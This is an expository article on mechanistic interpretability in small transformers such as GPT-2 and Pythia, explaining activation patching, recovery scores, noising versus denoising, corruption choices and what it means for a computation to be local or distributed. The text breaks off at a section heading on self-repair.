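# Where small language models store definitions and carry out reasoning: evidence from activation patching

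## How a small transformer produces an answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that predicts how a text continues. The network turns each piece of a text into a list of numbers, passes these lists through a stack of layers, and then gives a score to every possible next piece. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the parts of such networks compute their outputs.

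Researchers have asked whether some layers of the network hold the meanings of words while others carry out reasoning in several steps, and whether each job depends on a few components or many. Most of the evidence comes from small models, meaning transformers with up to about two billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and from activation patching. In activation patching, researchers copy internal states from one run of a model into another and measure how the answer changes.

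### One prompt through GPT-2 small

OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu and colleagues, describes a family of models trained on the text of millions of webpages. The smallest, GPT-2 small, has 124 million parameters and 12 layers. Researchers usually number the layers from 0 to 11, so "layer 9" is the tenth.

The *Exploratory Analysis Demo* for TransformerLens, a software library that many interpretability researchers use, gives GPT-2 small the prompt "After John and Mary went to the store ...". A sensible next word is "Mary".

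A fixed procedure first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 50,257. In this prompt, each word is one token, and so is the comma. The demo also adds a marker at the start, which brings the total to 17 tokens. The model then looks up each token in its embedding matrix, a table with one row of 768 numbers per token, and adds to that row another 768 numbers that encode the token's position. The two occurrences of "John" therefore start from the same row of the table and differ only in position.

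From here on, each position has its own running vector of 768 numbers, known as the residual stream. Layers do not replace this vector. They add to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and every layer takes its input from it and adds its output back. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, give the update for one layer in a single line, which in the numbering used here becomes

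$$x_i^{\,l+1} = x_i^{\,l} + a_i^{\,l} + m_i^{\,l}$$

The vector $x_i^{\,l}$ at token position $i$ enters layer $l$. The layer's attention heads add $a_i^{\,l}$ to it, and its MLP (multilayer perceptron, a simple feed-forward network) adds $m_i^{\,l}$. The sum, $x_i^{\,l+1}$, is the input to the next layer.

Attention heads move information between positions. GPT-2 small has 12 of them in each layer, 144 in all. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write their joint output as a sum:

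$$a_i = \sum_{h=1}^{12} \sum_{j \le i} \alpha^{h}_{ij}\; x_j\, W^{h}_{OV}$$

For each head $h$, the number $\alpha^{h}_{ij}$ is how much position $i$ takes from position $j$. These numbers lie between 0 and 1 and, for a given head and position $i$, add up to 1. Because $j \le i$, a head can draw only on the current token and earlier ones. To set $\alpha$, the head computes a "query" vector from the current position and a "key" vector from every position it can draw on. The better the key at position $j$ matches the query, the larger $\alpha^{h}_{ij}$ is. The matrix $W^{h}_{OV}$, which is separate from the matrices that produce the queries and keys, determines what the head extracts from each position and in what form it adds this to the stream.

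The MLP layer works on one position at a time:

$$m_i = g\big((x_i + a_i)\,W_{in}\big)\,W_{out}$$

Its input is the stream after the attention heads have added their part. The matrix $W_{in}$ turns the 768 numbers into 3,072 neuron values, the function $g$ suppresses most of the negative ones, and $W_{out}$ turns the outcome back into 768 numbers. On one influential reading, which Ferrando and colleagues set out, this is a kind of memory lookup. Each neuron's input weights act as a pattern detector, and its output weights are a vector that the neuron adds to the stream in proportion to how well the pattern matches. That reading is a large part of why researchers look for facts and definitions in MLP layers. (Both formulas leave out constant terms and a normalization step, which rescales the vector before each block receives it.)

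After layer 11, the model normalizes the vector at the last position, the final "to", and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix. This gives a raw score, or logit, for each of the 50,257 tokens, and the model then converts the logits into probabilities. "Mary" ranks first, with a logit of 18.09 and a probability of 70%. "The" follows with 4.7%, then "John" with a logit of 15.35 and a probability of 4.5%. The logit difference between the two names is 2.74, which makes "Mary" about 15 times as probable as "John". Researchers often prefer this difference to the probability because it isolates the choice between the names from other influences on the output, such as whether a name should come next at all.

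Every component only adds to the stream, so the final vector is a sum of contributions. If the last normalization factor is held fixed, each logit is also a sum, and we can calculate how much each layer directly adds to it. The TransformerLens demo does this for eight prompts of the same form, with an average logit difference of 3.55. Up to layer 7, the vector at the last position gives the right name no advantage. The attention heads in layer 9 then produce nearly all of the difference, and the heads in layers 10 and 11 reduce it somewhat.

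The steps before layer 9 are known in unusual detail. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced the computation back from the output and identified 26 heads that carry out most of it. At the second "John", some heads attend to the first and record that the name has occurred before, and where. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 pass this signal to the final "to". There it steers a later group of heads, mainly in layer 9, away from "John", so that they attend to "Mary" and copy that name toward the output. GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences of this kind.

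The model needs its MLP layers for this task, although they add almost nothing directly to the difference between the names. Wang and colleagues found that the model still performed well when they removed any single MLP layer except the first. When they removed all the MLP layers after the first, it could no longer do the task. Their account of the heads does not explain what these layers do.

### What "where" can mean

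The matrices in the formulas above consist of weights, which are learned in training and then stay the same for every prompt. The vectors $x$, $a$ and $m$ and the attention shares $\alpha$ are activations, which the model computes anew for each prompt. The question of where a model stores something can be about weights or activations, and for activations it can mean more than one thing.

When a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", some of its weights must encode the answer, because the prompt does not contain it. One question is which weights these are. Another is at which layer and token the information first appears in the activations during a run. It might, for example, already be present in the vector for "France" after a few layers. A third is from which layer the information is used to produce the output, since the last position may receive it only much later. These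 questions may have different answers, and an experiment that settles one can leave the others open.

GPT-2 small answers the prompt about John and Mary with a general procedure, held in its weights, for picking the name that has occurred once. The prompt supplies the names, and no weight records that Mary gets the milk. The information that decides between the names sits at the second "John" until about layer 7. Layers 7 and 8 move it to the last position, and the output gets the name itself mostly from layer 9. A researcher who looked only at the last position would therefore miss the decisive information at the second "John", which can be found several layers before layer 9 by copying activations between runs, as the TransformerLens demo does.

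Elhage and colleagues point out that information a layer adds to the stream stays there unless a later layer removes it. Finding a word's meaning in the vector after layer 8 therefore does not show that layer 8, rather than an earlier layer, produced it. Copying a whole vector from one run to another has a similar limit, because the copy includes everything that earlier layers wrote at that position. Such an experiment locates information in the activations and bears on the weights only indirectly. Converting intermediate vectors into scores for words gives even weaker evidence. Rai and colleagues caution that this technique yields correlations and does not establish that the model uses the information that researchers read from the vectors.

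### The models, and why they are small

Much of the evidence comes from two model families, GPT-2 and Pythia. GPT-2 comes in four sizes, all small by the standard used here. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues built the Pythia models specifically for research on how models change with training and size (*Pythia*, 2023). Pythia originally had eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Models with 14 and 31 million parameters were added later, and *Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale* (2024) uses them. The table lists the small models from the original releases. Its GPT-2 dimensions come from the *Model Selection Guide*, an online handbook for interpretability work.

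| Model | Parameters | Layers | Heads per layer | Numbers per vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 12 | 12 | 768 |
| GPT-2 medium | 355 million | 24 | 16 | 1,024 |
| GPT-2 large | 774 million | 36 | 20 | 1,280 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 48 | 25 | 1,600 |
| Pythia-70M | 70 million | 6 | 8 | 512 |
| Pythia-160M | 160 million | 12 | 12 | 768 |
| Pythia-410M | 410 million | 24 | 16 | 1,024 |
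| Pythia-1B | 1.0 billion | 16 | 8 | 2,048 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4 billion | 24 | 16 | 2,048 |

GPT-2 and Pythia models order the steps within a layer differently, which matters for claims about layers. In GPT-2, the MLP layer receives the stream after the attention heads of the same layer have added to it. In Pythia, the heads and the MLP layer work in parallel from the same input, so an MLP layer cannot use the output of the heads in the same layer. A computation that needs a head and then an MLP layer can therefore fit into one layer of GPT-2 but takes at least two in Pythia.

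Researchers choose small models mainly because they can test every part of them. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 MLP layers, so removing each in turn takes 156 experiments. Copying the residual stream at every layer and position of a 15-token prompt takes 180. The model runs on an ordinary computer, while the same search in a model with hundreds of times as many parameters is slow and expensive. Researchers can also build on earlier results. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses GPT-2 small and the task with the two names, partly because the single-token answer is easy to score and partly because researchers can compare their findings with the heads that earlier work identified.

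Unlike GPT-2, which is available only as final weights, Pythia includes 154 checkpoints for each model, which are copies of the weights saved at successive points in training. Its developers trained all sizes on the same data in the same order. Researchers can use the checkpoints to look for when an ability appears and which components changed.

Some models are small enough for researchers to train from scratch, which gives them control over both the data and the design. Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with at most two attention layers and no MLP layers. They found that only the two-layer models developed a mechanism for continuing repeated sequences, in which a head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. The mechanism needs two layers because one head must record which token preceded each token before a head in a later layer can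 use that information. Training large commercial models at different depths to test this would be far too expensive.

It is much less certain that findings from small models hold for large ones. Wang and colleagues took a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up. A small set of heads again affected the output directly, but some did not attend to either name, which suggests a more complicated procedure. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) ran a more systematic test in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*. They learned a mapping from the important components of a smaller model to those of a larger one, then measured how well the predicted components alone reproduced the larger model's behavior. Between Llama-3 models of 1 and 3 billion parameters, predictions for tasks left out of training scored 0.44 on average, against 0.25 for a random mapping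 and 0.38 for components found by analyzing the larger model directly. On the two-name task the margin was thin, 0.31 against 0.25. Predictions became less accurate as the size gap grew and were considerably worse for the Qwen2.5 family.

Differences in architecture may be a bigger obstacle than size to applying findings from one model to another. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compared Pythia with Qwen2.5, in which groups of heads share some of their matrices, as in many recent models. To cut a model's accuracy on simple facts by 80%, Venkatesh had to remove 50 heads from Pythia-1.4B but only one from Qwen2.5-1.5B. The most important head for facts was in layer 4 of Qwen2.5-0.5B and layer 0 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, so even within a model family, its location at one size did not predict its location at the next.

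It is unclear how much of this contrast reflects where the models store facts. Every later layer depends on layer 0, so removing a head there may damage the model's processing in general. The comparison removals do not rule this out because they were in other layers. Venkatesh also acknowledges that the two families differ in training data, tokens and training method as well as in the design of their heads. Separating these influences would require models trained alike except for the shared matrices.

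## Activation patching and the recovery score

Removing a head, as Venkatesh did in Pythia and Qwen2.5, can damage far more than the ability under study. Activation patching reduces this problem by replacing an activation with the corresponding one from a similar prompt, so most of the information in it stays the same. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". The model's activations reflect that the text is in English, that it states a location and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Deleting an activation may disturb all of this. Copying activations from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, and copying them from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" changes only the language.

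### The procedure

*PatchLens* (2026), an introduction to interpretability methods for non-experts, describes the standard experiment as two prompts and three runs of the model. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, works through a version in GPT-2 small with the two-name task:

1. Choose two prompts with different answers. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which calls for "Mary". In the corrupted prompt the second "John" becomes "Mary", so the answer becomes "John". The prompts have the same number of tokens, so their positions correspond one to one.
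2. Run the model on the clean prompt and cache its activations, that is, save them for later use.
3. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and record the logit difference, "Mary" minus "John". If the model does the task, this is negative.
4. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one activation with its saved counterpart, for example the residual stream entering layer 5 at the second name. The model computes everything after that point from the altered state.
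5. Read the logit difference of this patched run, then repeat steps 4 and 5 for other layers and positions.

These 15-token prompts require 180 patches, 120 of which are certain to have no effect. The ten tokens before the changed name are the same in both prompts, and attention heads use only the current and earlier positions, so all activations at those ten positions are the same too.

Among the remaining 60, patching the second name restored the clean answer before layers 7 and 8, and patching the final "to" restored it after them. In those two layers, the information moved from the second name to the final "to" without passing through any of the tokens in between.

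This traces where the model carries the information about which name comes second, but not what the model does with it. Nanda points out that GPT-2 small could detect the repetition at the second name and then send a signal to the last position, or send the name itself and compare it with the earlier names at the last position. Both mechanisms would produce the same patching results. It took a closer analysis of individual heads by Wang and colleagues to show that the model detects the repetition first.

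### The recovery score

A model may separate one pair of answers much more strongly than another, which makes raw logit differences hard to compare. Researchers therefore usually express the effect of a patch as a share of the gap between the two unpatched runs:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

Each term is the logit difference between the same two answers. To take an invented example, suppose the clean run gives +4 in favor of "Mary", the corrupted run gives −3 and the patched run gives +0.5. Then

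$$\text{recovery} = \frac{0.5 - (-3)}{4 - (-3)} = \frac{3.5}{7} = 50\%$$

A patch that has no effect scores 0%, and one that fully restores the clean logit difference scores 100%. The score is negative if the patch pushes the model further toward the corrupted answer, and it exceeds 100% if the patched run favors the clean answer more than the clean run did.

The subtractions remove any constant preference between the answers. For example, according to Nanda, GPT-2 small favors "John" over "Mary" by about 1 logit regardless of the prompt. This preference shifts all three terms equally, so it cancels. The division, however, can exaggerate small changes. If the clean and corrupted scores are only 0.2 apart, a negligible change of 0.1 counts as 50% recovery. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, avoided such cases by keeping only prompts that the model answered correctly with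 a logit difference of more than 1.

Even a patch that wrecks the computation can get a middling score. Suppose a patch leaves all the logits equal, so that the model gives every word the same probability. The logit difference is then 0, and recovery in the invented example is 3/7, or 43%, not far below the 50% of the patch that seemed to work. Nanda notes that when the clean and corrupted scores are equal and opposite, setting the logits to zero "recovers" 50%. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the logits of the two answers separately, to see whether the patch raised the right answer's logit or only lowered the wrong one's.

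### When full recovery is guaranteed

Some patches score 100% whatever the model has learned. The plainest case is copying the final logits of the clean run into the corrupted run. The patched score is then the clean score, and the formula reduces to

$$\frac{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}} = 1$$

Copying the whole residual stream from the clean run at every position also gives full recovery, because each layer gets its input only from the stream. If researchers replace the vectors entering layer 5 at all 15 positions, layers 5 to 11 receive exactly what they received in the clean run and must compute the same output. The same argument applies to every layer from 0 to 11. Even an untrained model with random weights would show full recovery at every layer, provided that its clean and corrupted scores differed. A score of 100% from this test confirms that the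 software copies activations correctly, but it gives no evidence about which layer holds a definition or carries out a step of reasoning.

Patches at a single position can also have guaranteed results. In Nanda's experiment, the prompts differ only in the second name, so copying the residual stream at that position before layer 0 turns the corrupted prompt into the clean one. Copying the stream at the last position after layer 11 must also restore the clean prediction, because the model computes its prediction from that vector alone. The experiment shows how the information moves between these two positions. It could have spread over several tokens or moved gradually, but in GPT-2 small it did neither.

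High recovery is more informative when the patch replaces less of the model's state. If patching the output of one head at one position closes most of the gap, that is a substantial finding, because the experiment's design did not guarantee it.

### Restoring an answer or breaking it

Researchers can also copy activations from the corrupted run into the clean one. Many call this noising, and call copying from clean to corrupted denoising. Denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the clean answer, while noising tests whether the model needs the clean activation to keep that answer. In noising, researchers look for the patches that do the most damage, measured as the share of the gap that the model loses, (clean − patched) / (clean − corrupted). This is the counterpart of recovery.

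Noising and denoising can give different results for the same component. Heimersheim and Nanda explain why with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in layer 0 copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in layer 1 responds to the two words together. Corrupting either the head's output or the neuron breaks the answer, so noising shows that both are necessary. For denoising, the corrupted prompt consists of random words, so restoring the head's output does nothing because "Peace" is still missing. Restoring the neuron brings back "Prize", since its clean value already reflects all the computation before it.

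Denoising can therefore succeed in a late layer even if the decisive computation happened much earlier. Noising has the opposite problem when either of two components can supply the answer by itself. Restoring one is enough to recover the answer, but corrupting only one leaves the answer intact while the other still works, so noising may miss both.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured the discrepancy in GPT-2 small. They patched each of its 144 heads in both directions on 1,000 pairs of prompts for the two-name task, using corrupted prompts that contained three unrelated names. Restoring head 9 in layer 9, one of the heads that copy the right name to the output, raised the logit difference by 2.575 on average, more than any other head. Corrupting the same head lowered it by only 0.294, ranking it twelfth. Across all heads, the rank correlation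 between the two directions was 0.51.

The correlation rose to 0.92 when the corrupted prompts only swapped the two names. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the discrepancy depends on how much the activations differ between the two runs and on how strongly the component's effect depends on the rest of the model. The choice of direction therefore tends to matter less when the prompts are closely matched. When the prompts differ more, a ranking of heads or layers means little unless the researchers report the direction.

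### Prompts, metrics and layers

Patching can reveal only components whose activations differ between the two prompts, so what researchers can find depends on the corrupted prompt they choose. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count letters, uses three corruptions of "The number of a's in apple is". One changes "apple" to "ada", another changes the letter to "p", and the third changes both. Changing the word lets researchers trace information about the word's letters, while changing the letter lets them trace information about which letter the question is about.

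Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that patching results for the same task in GPT-2 small depended on which names they corrupted. When they corrupted the second occurrence of the repeated name, patching missed most of the three heads that copy the right name to the output. When they corrupted the two names in the first clause instead, almost every variant of the method found all three.

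This problem particularly affects research on word meaning. When two prompts differ by a single word, the two words usually differ in spelling, frequency and the words that tend to follow them, as well as in meaning. A patch between the prompts traces all these differences together unless researchers match the words closely.

The results also depend on the metric. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a patch that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability of the answer by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Accuracy is cruder still, because it changes only when one answer overtakes another. Heimersheim and Nanda favor the logit difference for exploring a model, mainly because each component contributes to it roughly linearly, and they recommend computing several metrics and comparing them.

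Zhang and Nanda show that activation patching can miss components entirely because of the metric used. In GPT-2 small, two heads lower the score of the correct name in the two-name task. The corrupted run had already reduced that name's probability to about 3% on average. Since a probability cannot fall below zero, restoring one of these heads could lower it only slightly, and the head went undetected. The logit difference has no lower limit, and patching with that metric detected both heads.

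The metric also affected which positions looked important, so a claim that a model handles a fact at one particular token can depend largely on the choice of metric. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda restored the outputs of MLP layers at different tokens of the subject (such as a landmark's name) in factual prompts. The total effect at the subject's last token was 4.33 times the effect at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference.

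Researchers also decide how much to copy at once. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with the residual stream to narrow down the layers and positions, then patching the outputs of MLP layers and single attention heads. A copied stream vector includes the outputs of all earlier layers, so finding which layer produces a piece of information requires the narrower patches.

If single layers have small effects, researchers sometimes patch a window of neighboring layers together. Zhang and Nanda compared this with summing the effects of patching the same layers one at a time, again using MLP outputs and factual prompts in GPT-2 XL. The joint patch gave a peak 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum for windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, respectively. Patching single layers gave a weak peak. The layers in a window may do something together that none does alone, or the joint patch may keep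 corrupted information from entering between them. In either case, the peak measures the effect of the whole window and can't be attributed to its middle layer.

### Random noise or replaced words

In 2023, researchers had no agreed way of corrupting a prompt. Some replaced the key word with a similar one, as in the examples so far. Others kept the prompt and added Gaussian noise (random numbers drawn from a normal distribution) to the embeddings of the key tokens. Noise is convenient because it does not require a second prompt of matching length. Zhang and Nanda found that the choice of method made a large difference in GPT-2.

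The first experiment used GPT-2 XL and 145 pairs of factual prompts. The researchers corrupted the subject, either with noise or by replacing words, and then restored the outputs of five neighboring MLP layers at a time at the subject's last token. Recovery peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak hardly stood out with replaced words. Across windows of different sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. The noise results alone would have given researchers much stronger grounds for saying that the middle layers retrieve the fact.

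The experiments on GPT-2 small suggest why. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second name in 500 prompts of the two-name task, either by adding noise or by replacing the word, and the two methods picked out different sets of heads. Under noise, one head in layer 0 appeared to harm performance, although earlier work had shown that it helps by detecting the repeated name. Noise had largely removed its attention to the first occurrence of that name. Noise also disrupted the heads that copy the right name to the output. Their attention to that name fell from 58% in clean runs to 26%, and 21% went to the first occurrence of the wrong name. When the word was replaced, these heads attended to the other name as strongly as they normally attend to the right one.

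Zhang and Nanda then restored the heads in layers 7 and 8 that normally steer this attention. Recovery was 104% after word replacement but 49% after noise. The noise had evidently disrupted more than the information about the names, so restoring those heads could not fully repair the computation.

Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing words where possible and using noise only when no suitable replacement exists. They are concerned that noise puts the model into states that never occurred in training, but they do not conclude that results from noise are false. In some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, word replacement gave sharper peaks than noise.

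Heimersheim and Nanda agreed on this point in 2024, reporting that noise had fallen out of use, partly because the model can still give the right answer if slightly too little is added. The two papers share an author, so their agreement is not independent. But concern about unnatural states has since led other researchers to examine patching itself, including patches between two ordinary prompts.

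Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that several common interventions produce activations unlike those the model computes by itself. This can happen even when every part of the patched activation comes from a natural one. Suppose that the natural activations fill a disc. Combining the horizontal coordinate of one point at the edge with the vertical coordinate of another can give a point outside the disc. Grant and colleagues call the result harmless if later layers ignore the difference. It is harmful if it triggers a mechanism that the model never uses on ordinary text, because the patch may then produce the expected answer for the wrong reason.

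Liu and Chen looked for harmful cases in GPT-2 small and Pythia-1.4B, among other models. After each successful patch, they ran the model again, keeping every neuron in the later MLP layers within its normal range for when the model gives that answer. Then they measured how much of the preference for the answer disappeared. Where researchers had copied a whole activation vector, no successful patch in either model depended heavily on neurons outside their normal range. That is reassuring, but the test can miss harmful mechanisms. When Liu and Chen planted artificial mechanisms in the models, they detected most of those that drove neurons to abnormal values, but at most 2.6% of those that combined normal values in an abnormal way. The test also covers only neurons at the last position and excludes mechanisms that work through attention.

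The same study shows that a more elaborate kind of patching, in which researchers train an algorithm to find the part of a vector that changes the answer, can mislead. In a version of GPT-2 small with planted mechanisms that drove neurons out of their normal range, the search relied heavily on those mechanisms in a task about choosing "he" or "she". Between 90% and 95% of its successes came mainly from a mechanism that the model does not use on normal prompts. Copying a whole activation gives the researcher less freedom, so there is less opportunity to find a misleading success.

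Guidance from 2026 mostly concerns how much to conclude from a patch. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, advises combining patching with ablation, prompts not used in the discovery, and control patches of unrelated activations. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) show in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* that patching single components can miss interactions between them. They ask researchers to save the internal states each patch produces and to record whether they set their criteria before or after looking at the data.

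### Related methods and probes

In 2022, Meng and colleagues used the name "causal tracing" for their method of locating facts in GPT-2 XL. They added noise to the subject of a sentence and then restored activations from the clean run. Other researchers use the name for any patch from a clean run into a corrupted one, so Heimersheim and Nanda suggest avoiding it as ambiguous.

In an ablation, researchers set a component's output to zero or to its average over many prompts and see what the model can no longer do. In path patching, which is narrower than ordinary patching, they change only what one component passes to one later component, and every other part of the model receives the original value. This lets them test whether a head affects the output directly or through another head.

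Attribution patching is a fast approximation. It uses the gradient, which gives the rate at which the logit difference $s$ would change if an activation $a$ changed slightly:

$$\text{estimated effect} = (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \frac{\partial s}{\partial a}$$

For patches from clean to corrupted, researchers calculate the gradient on the corrupted run. They can then estimate the effect of patching each activation in the model from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which calculates the gradients. Nanda calculates that this method is about 30,000 times faster than exact patching for all heads and positions in GPT-2 XL with a 100-token prompt.

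The estimate assumes that the effect changes linearly with the activation. In GPT-2 small, Nanda found this assumption acceptable for head outputs but poor for the whole residual stream and the first MLP layer. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identify two reasons why the method can overlook important components. First, attention may be so concentrated on one token that small changes have almost no effect, although the full replacement would have a large one. Second, a component's direct effect may nearly cancel its effect through later layers, so that a small error in the estimate hides a real influence. They recommend using the method to shortlist components and then patching those exactly.

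Attention knockout blocks a route between tokens. Researchers set the attention from one position to another to zero, usually over a range of layers, and check whether the model's answer gets worse. If it does, the answer probably depended on information moving along that route in those layers.

In back-patching, researchers run a prompt and take the vector at some position in a late layer, then run the same prompt again with that vector inserted at the same position in an earlier layer. If a wrong answer becomes right, the model may have originally computed the necessary information too late for the remaining layers to use it. This makes the method useful for questions that require two steps.

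All of these methods alter a run or, in the case of attribution patching, estimate what an alteration would do. A probe, by contrast, is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some property from stored activations, such as whether a word names an animal. If it succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it, since later layers can ignore much of what a vector of 768 numbers contains. Researchers can test whether the model uses the information by patching the same vector and seeing whether the answer changes.

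If a patch has no effect, the patched activation may still carry the information, because the model may hold a second copy elsewhere. A successful patch shows only that replacing that activation changes the answer on the prompts tested. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) therefore goes too far when it credits the method with "definitive causal claims".

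## What it means for a computation to be local or distributed

Calling a computation local implies that the rest of the model contributes little to it, which a successful patch does not show.

The claim has a precise meaning only once researchers have fixed the clean and corrupted prompts, the metric, and the kind of component they are counting, such as layers, attention heads or neurons. A computation is then local if some small set of components passes two tests:

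- The set is sufficient. The model keeps the clean answer when every component outside the set has its output from the corrupted run, while those inside compute from whatever reaches them.
- The set is necessary. The model loses the clean answer when only the components in the set have their corrupted outputs.

The computation is distributed if only large sets are sufficient. If a small set is sufficient but not necessary, the model has more than one way to reach the answer, and neither "local" nor "distributed" fits well.

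No agreed threshold separates a small set of components from a large one. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest weighing the set's size against the performance it recovers. They consider recovering 80% of the performance with 1% of the components more impressive than recovering 90% with 10%.

Restoring a single component is a weaker test than the sufficiency test above. It can reveal a point through which all the necessary information passes, such as the neuron in the "Nobel Peace" example. Heimersheim and Nanda call such a point a cross-section of the circuit. The test does not reveal everything that produced the information.

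### Layers, neurons and tokens

A computation can be local in one respect and distributed in another. If one MLP layer retrieves a definition, and a thousand of its neurons each supply a thousandth of the result, the computation is local in depth but distributed over neurons. Conversely, the two-name circuit in GPT-2 small consists of 26 of the model's 144 heads, but these are spread from the first half of the model to its last layer.

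The literature uses "distributed" to describe both representations spread across neurons and reasoning spread over layers. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) uses the first sense, in which a representation is a pattern across many neurons, each of which may also take part in other patterns. The paper cites a small network that had learned to compare the outcomes of two comparisons. The network followed the expected steps exactly, but researchers could see this only by examining combinations of neurons. A claim that reasoning is distributed over layers needs different evidence.

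The table shows which patching results would support each arrangement, provided that the components' effects simply add up.

| Arrangement | Patching one layer's output | Patching one neuron or head |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, few components | One layer has a large effect | A few components account for that layer's effect |
| One layer, many components | One layer has a large effect | No component has much effect alone |
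| Many layers, few components in each | Many layers have some effect | A few components account for each layer's effect |
| Many layers, many components in each | Many layers have some effect | No component has much effect alone |

These patches must replace a layer's own output, not the whole residual stream. Locality also depends on token position, since a computation can use many layers at one token or one layer at many tokens.

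### Two toy circuits

The effects often do not add up, and two toy circuits show why. In both, components A and B feed an output C. Let $a$ and $b$ equal 1 when the component has its clean output and 0 when it has its corrupted one. An AND circuit gives the clean answer only if both are clean, and an OR circuit gives it if either is:

$$C_{\text{AND}} = ab \qquad\qquad C_{\text{OR}} = a + b - ab$$

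| Circuit | Recovery when only A is restored | Loss when only A is corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 0% | 100% |
| OR | 100% | 0% |
| Additive, $C = (a+b)/2$ | 50% | 50% |

A researcher who only restored components would wrongly conclude that neither A nor B matters in the AND circuit, and one who only corrupted components would conclude the same about the OR circuit. The two methods agree only in the additive circuit.

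Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the gap between the two measurements is an interaction:

$$\text{loss from corrupting} = \text{gain from restoring} + \text{interaction}$$

The interaction measures how much a component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. It is +100% in the AND circuit, −100% in the OR circuit and zero in the additive one. For head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, it was −2.281 logits, which accounts for the gap between the two effects reported earlier.

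Nine heads help GPT-2 small detect a repeated name. All nine ranked among the 26 most important heads when Vaidyanathan and colleagues corrupted them, but only one did when the team restored them. The corrupted prompts contained three unrelated names, so a restored head had no repetition to use.

To find out which components back each other up, researchers have to patch them at the same time, because a negative interaction is not a reliable sign that a component has a backup. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this with four heads known as backups for the name-copying heads. All four had negative interactions with the rest of the model, but when the researchers also removed the name-copying heads, the effects of three of them barely changed. The effect of another backup head, whose interaction was close to zero, rose from 0.05 to 0.31.

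### Why partial recovery at one layer leaves the rest open

Suppose that restoring layer 5 recovers 40% of the gap. It is natural to conclude that the other 60% lies in other layers, but this follows only if the effects are additive. Let $a$ stand for the contribution of layer 5 and $b$ for an independent contribution from layer 9, and suppose that the score is

$$0.4a + 0.6ab$$

Restoring layer 5 alone gives a score of 40%, and restoring layer 9 alone gives 0%. Corrupting layer 5 destroys the whole answer, so all of the computation depends on that layer. The missing 60% could come from a step that needs both layers, or from another token or component within layer 5 that the patch left out. The 40% score doesn't distinguish between these explanations, which matters for the 2025 claim that definitions are local and reasoning is distributed.

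Real models sometimes behave this way. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) studied how OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters represent instructions, such as one to state whether an animal can fly. They saved the residual stream at the instruction's last token. Then they gave the model only the question, preceded by a filler token, and copied the saved vector into the filler's position at one or two layers. In the 1-billion-parameter model, patching layers 3 and 7 together raised the rank of the right answer much more than patching either alone. Across tasks, patching the best pairs of layers had a larger effect than the layers' separate effects combined.

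A likely reason is that the layers after a patch at layer 3 have no instruction to attend to, so the vector that reaches layer 7 lacks what they would normally add. The patch at layer 7 supplies it. Bigoulaeva and colleagues tested only the ten best pairs for each task, so their result shows that such pairs exist but doesn't show that layers usually combine this way. Even so, it shows that single-layer scores can't be treated as shares of a whole.

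The effects of groups of components can depart even further from simple addition. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues corrupted the 26 heads of the two-name circuit, the logit difference fell by 4.75. When they corrupted all 144 heads in the model, it fell by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit helped the model while the circuit was intact, and corrupting them alone lowered the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit was corrupted, they pushed the model toward the wrong name, so corrupting them as well raised the logit difference by 1.08. Because their effect depends on the state of the circuit, it makes little sense to assign these heads a percentage of the answer.

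### Self-repair

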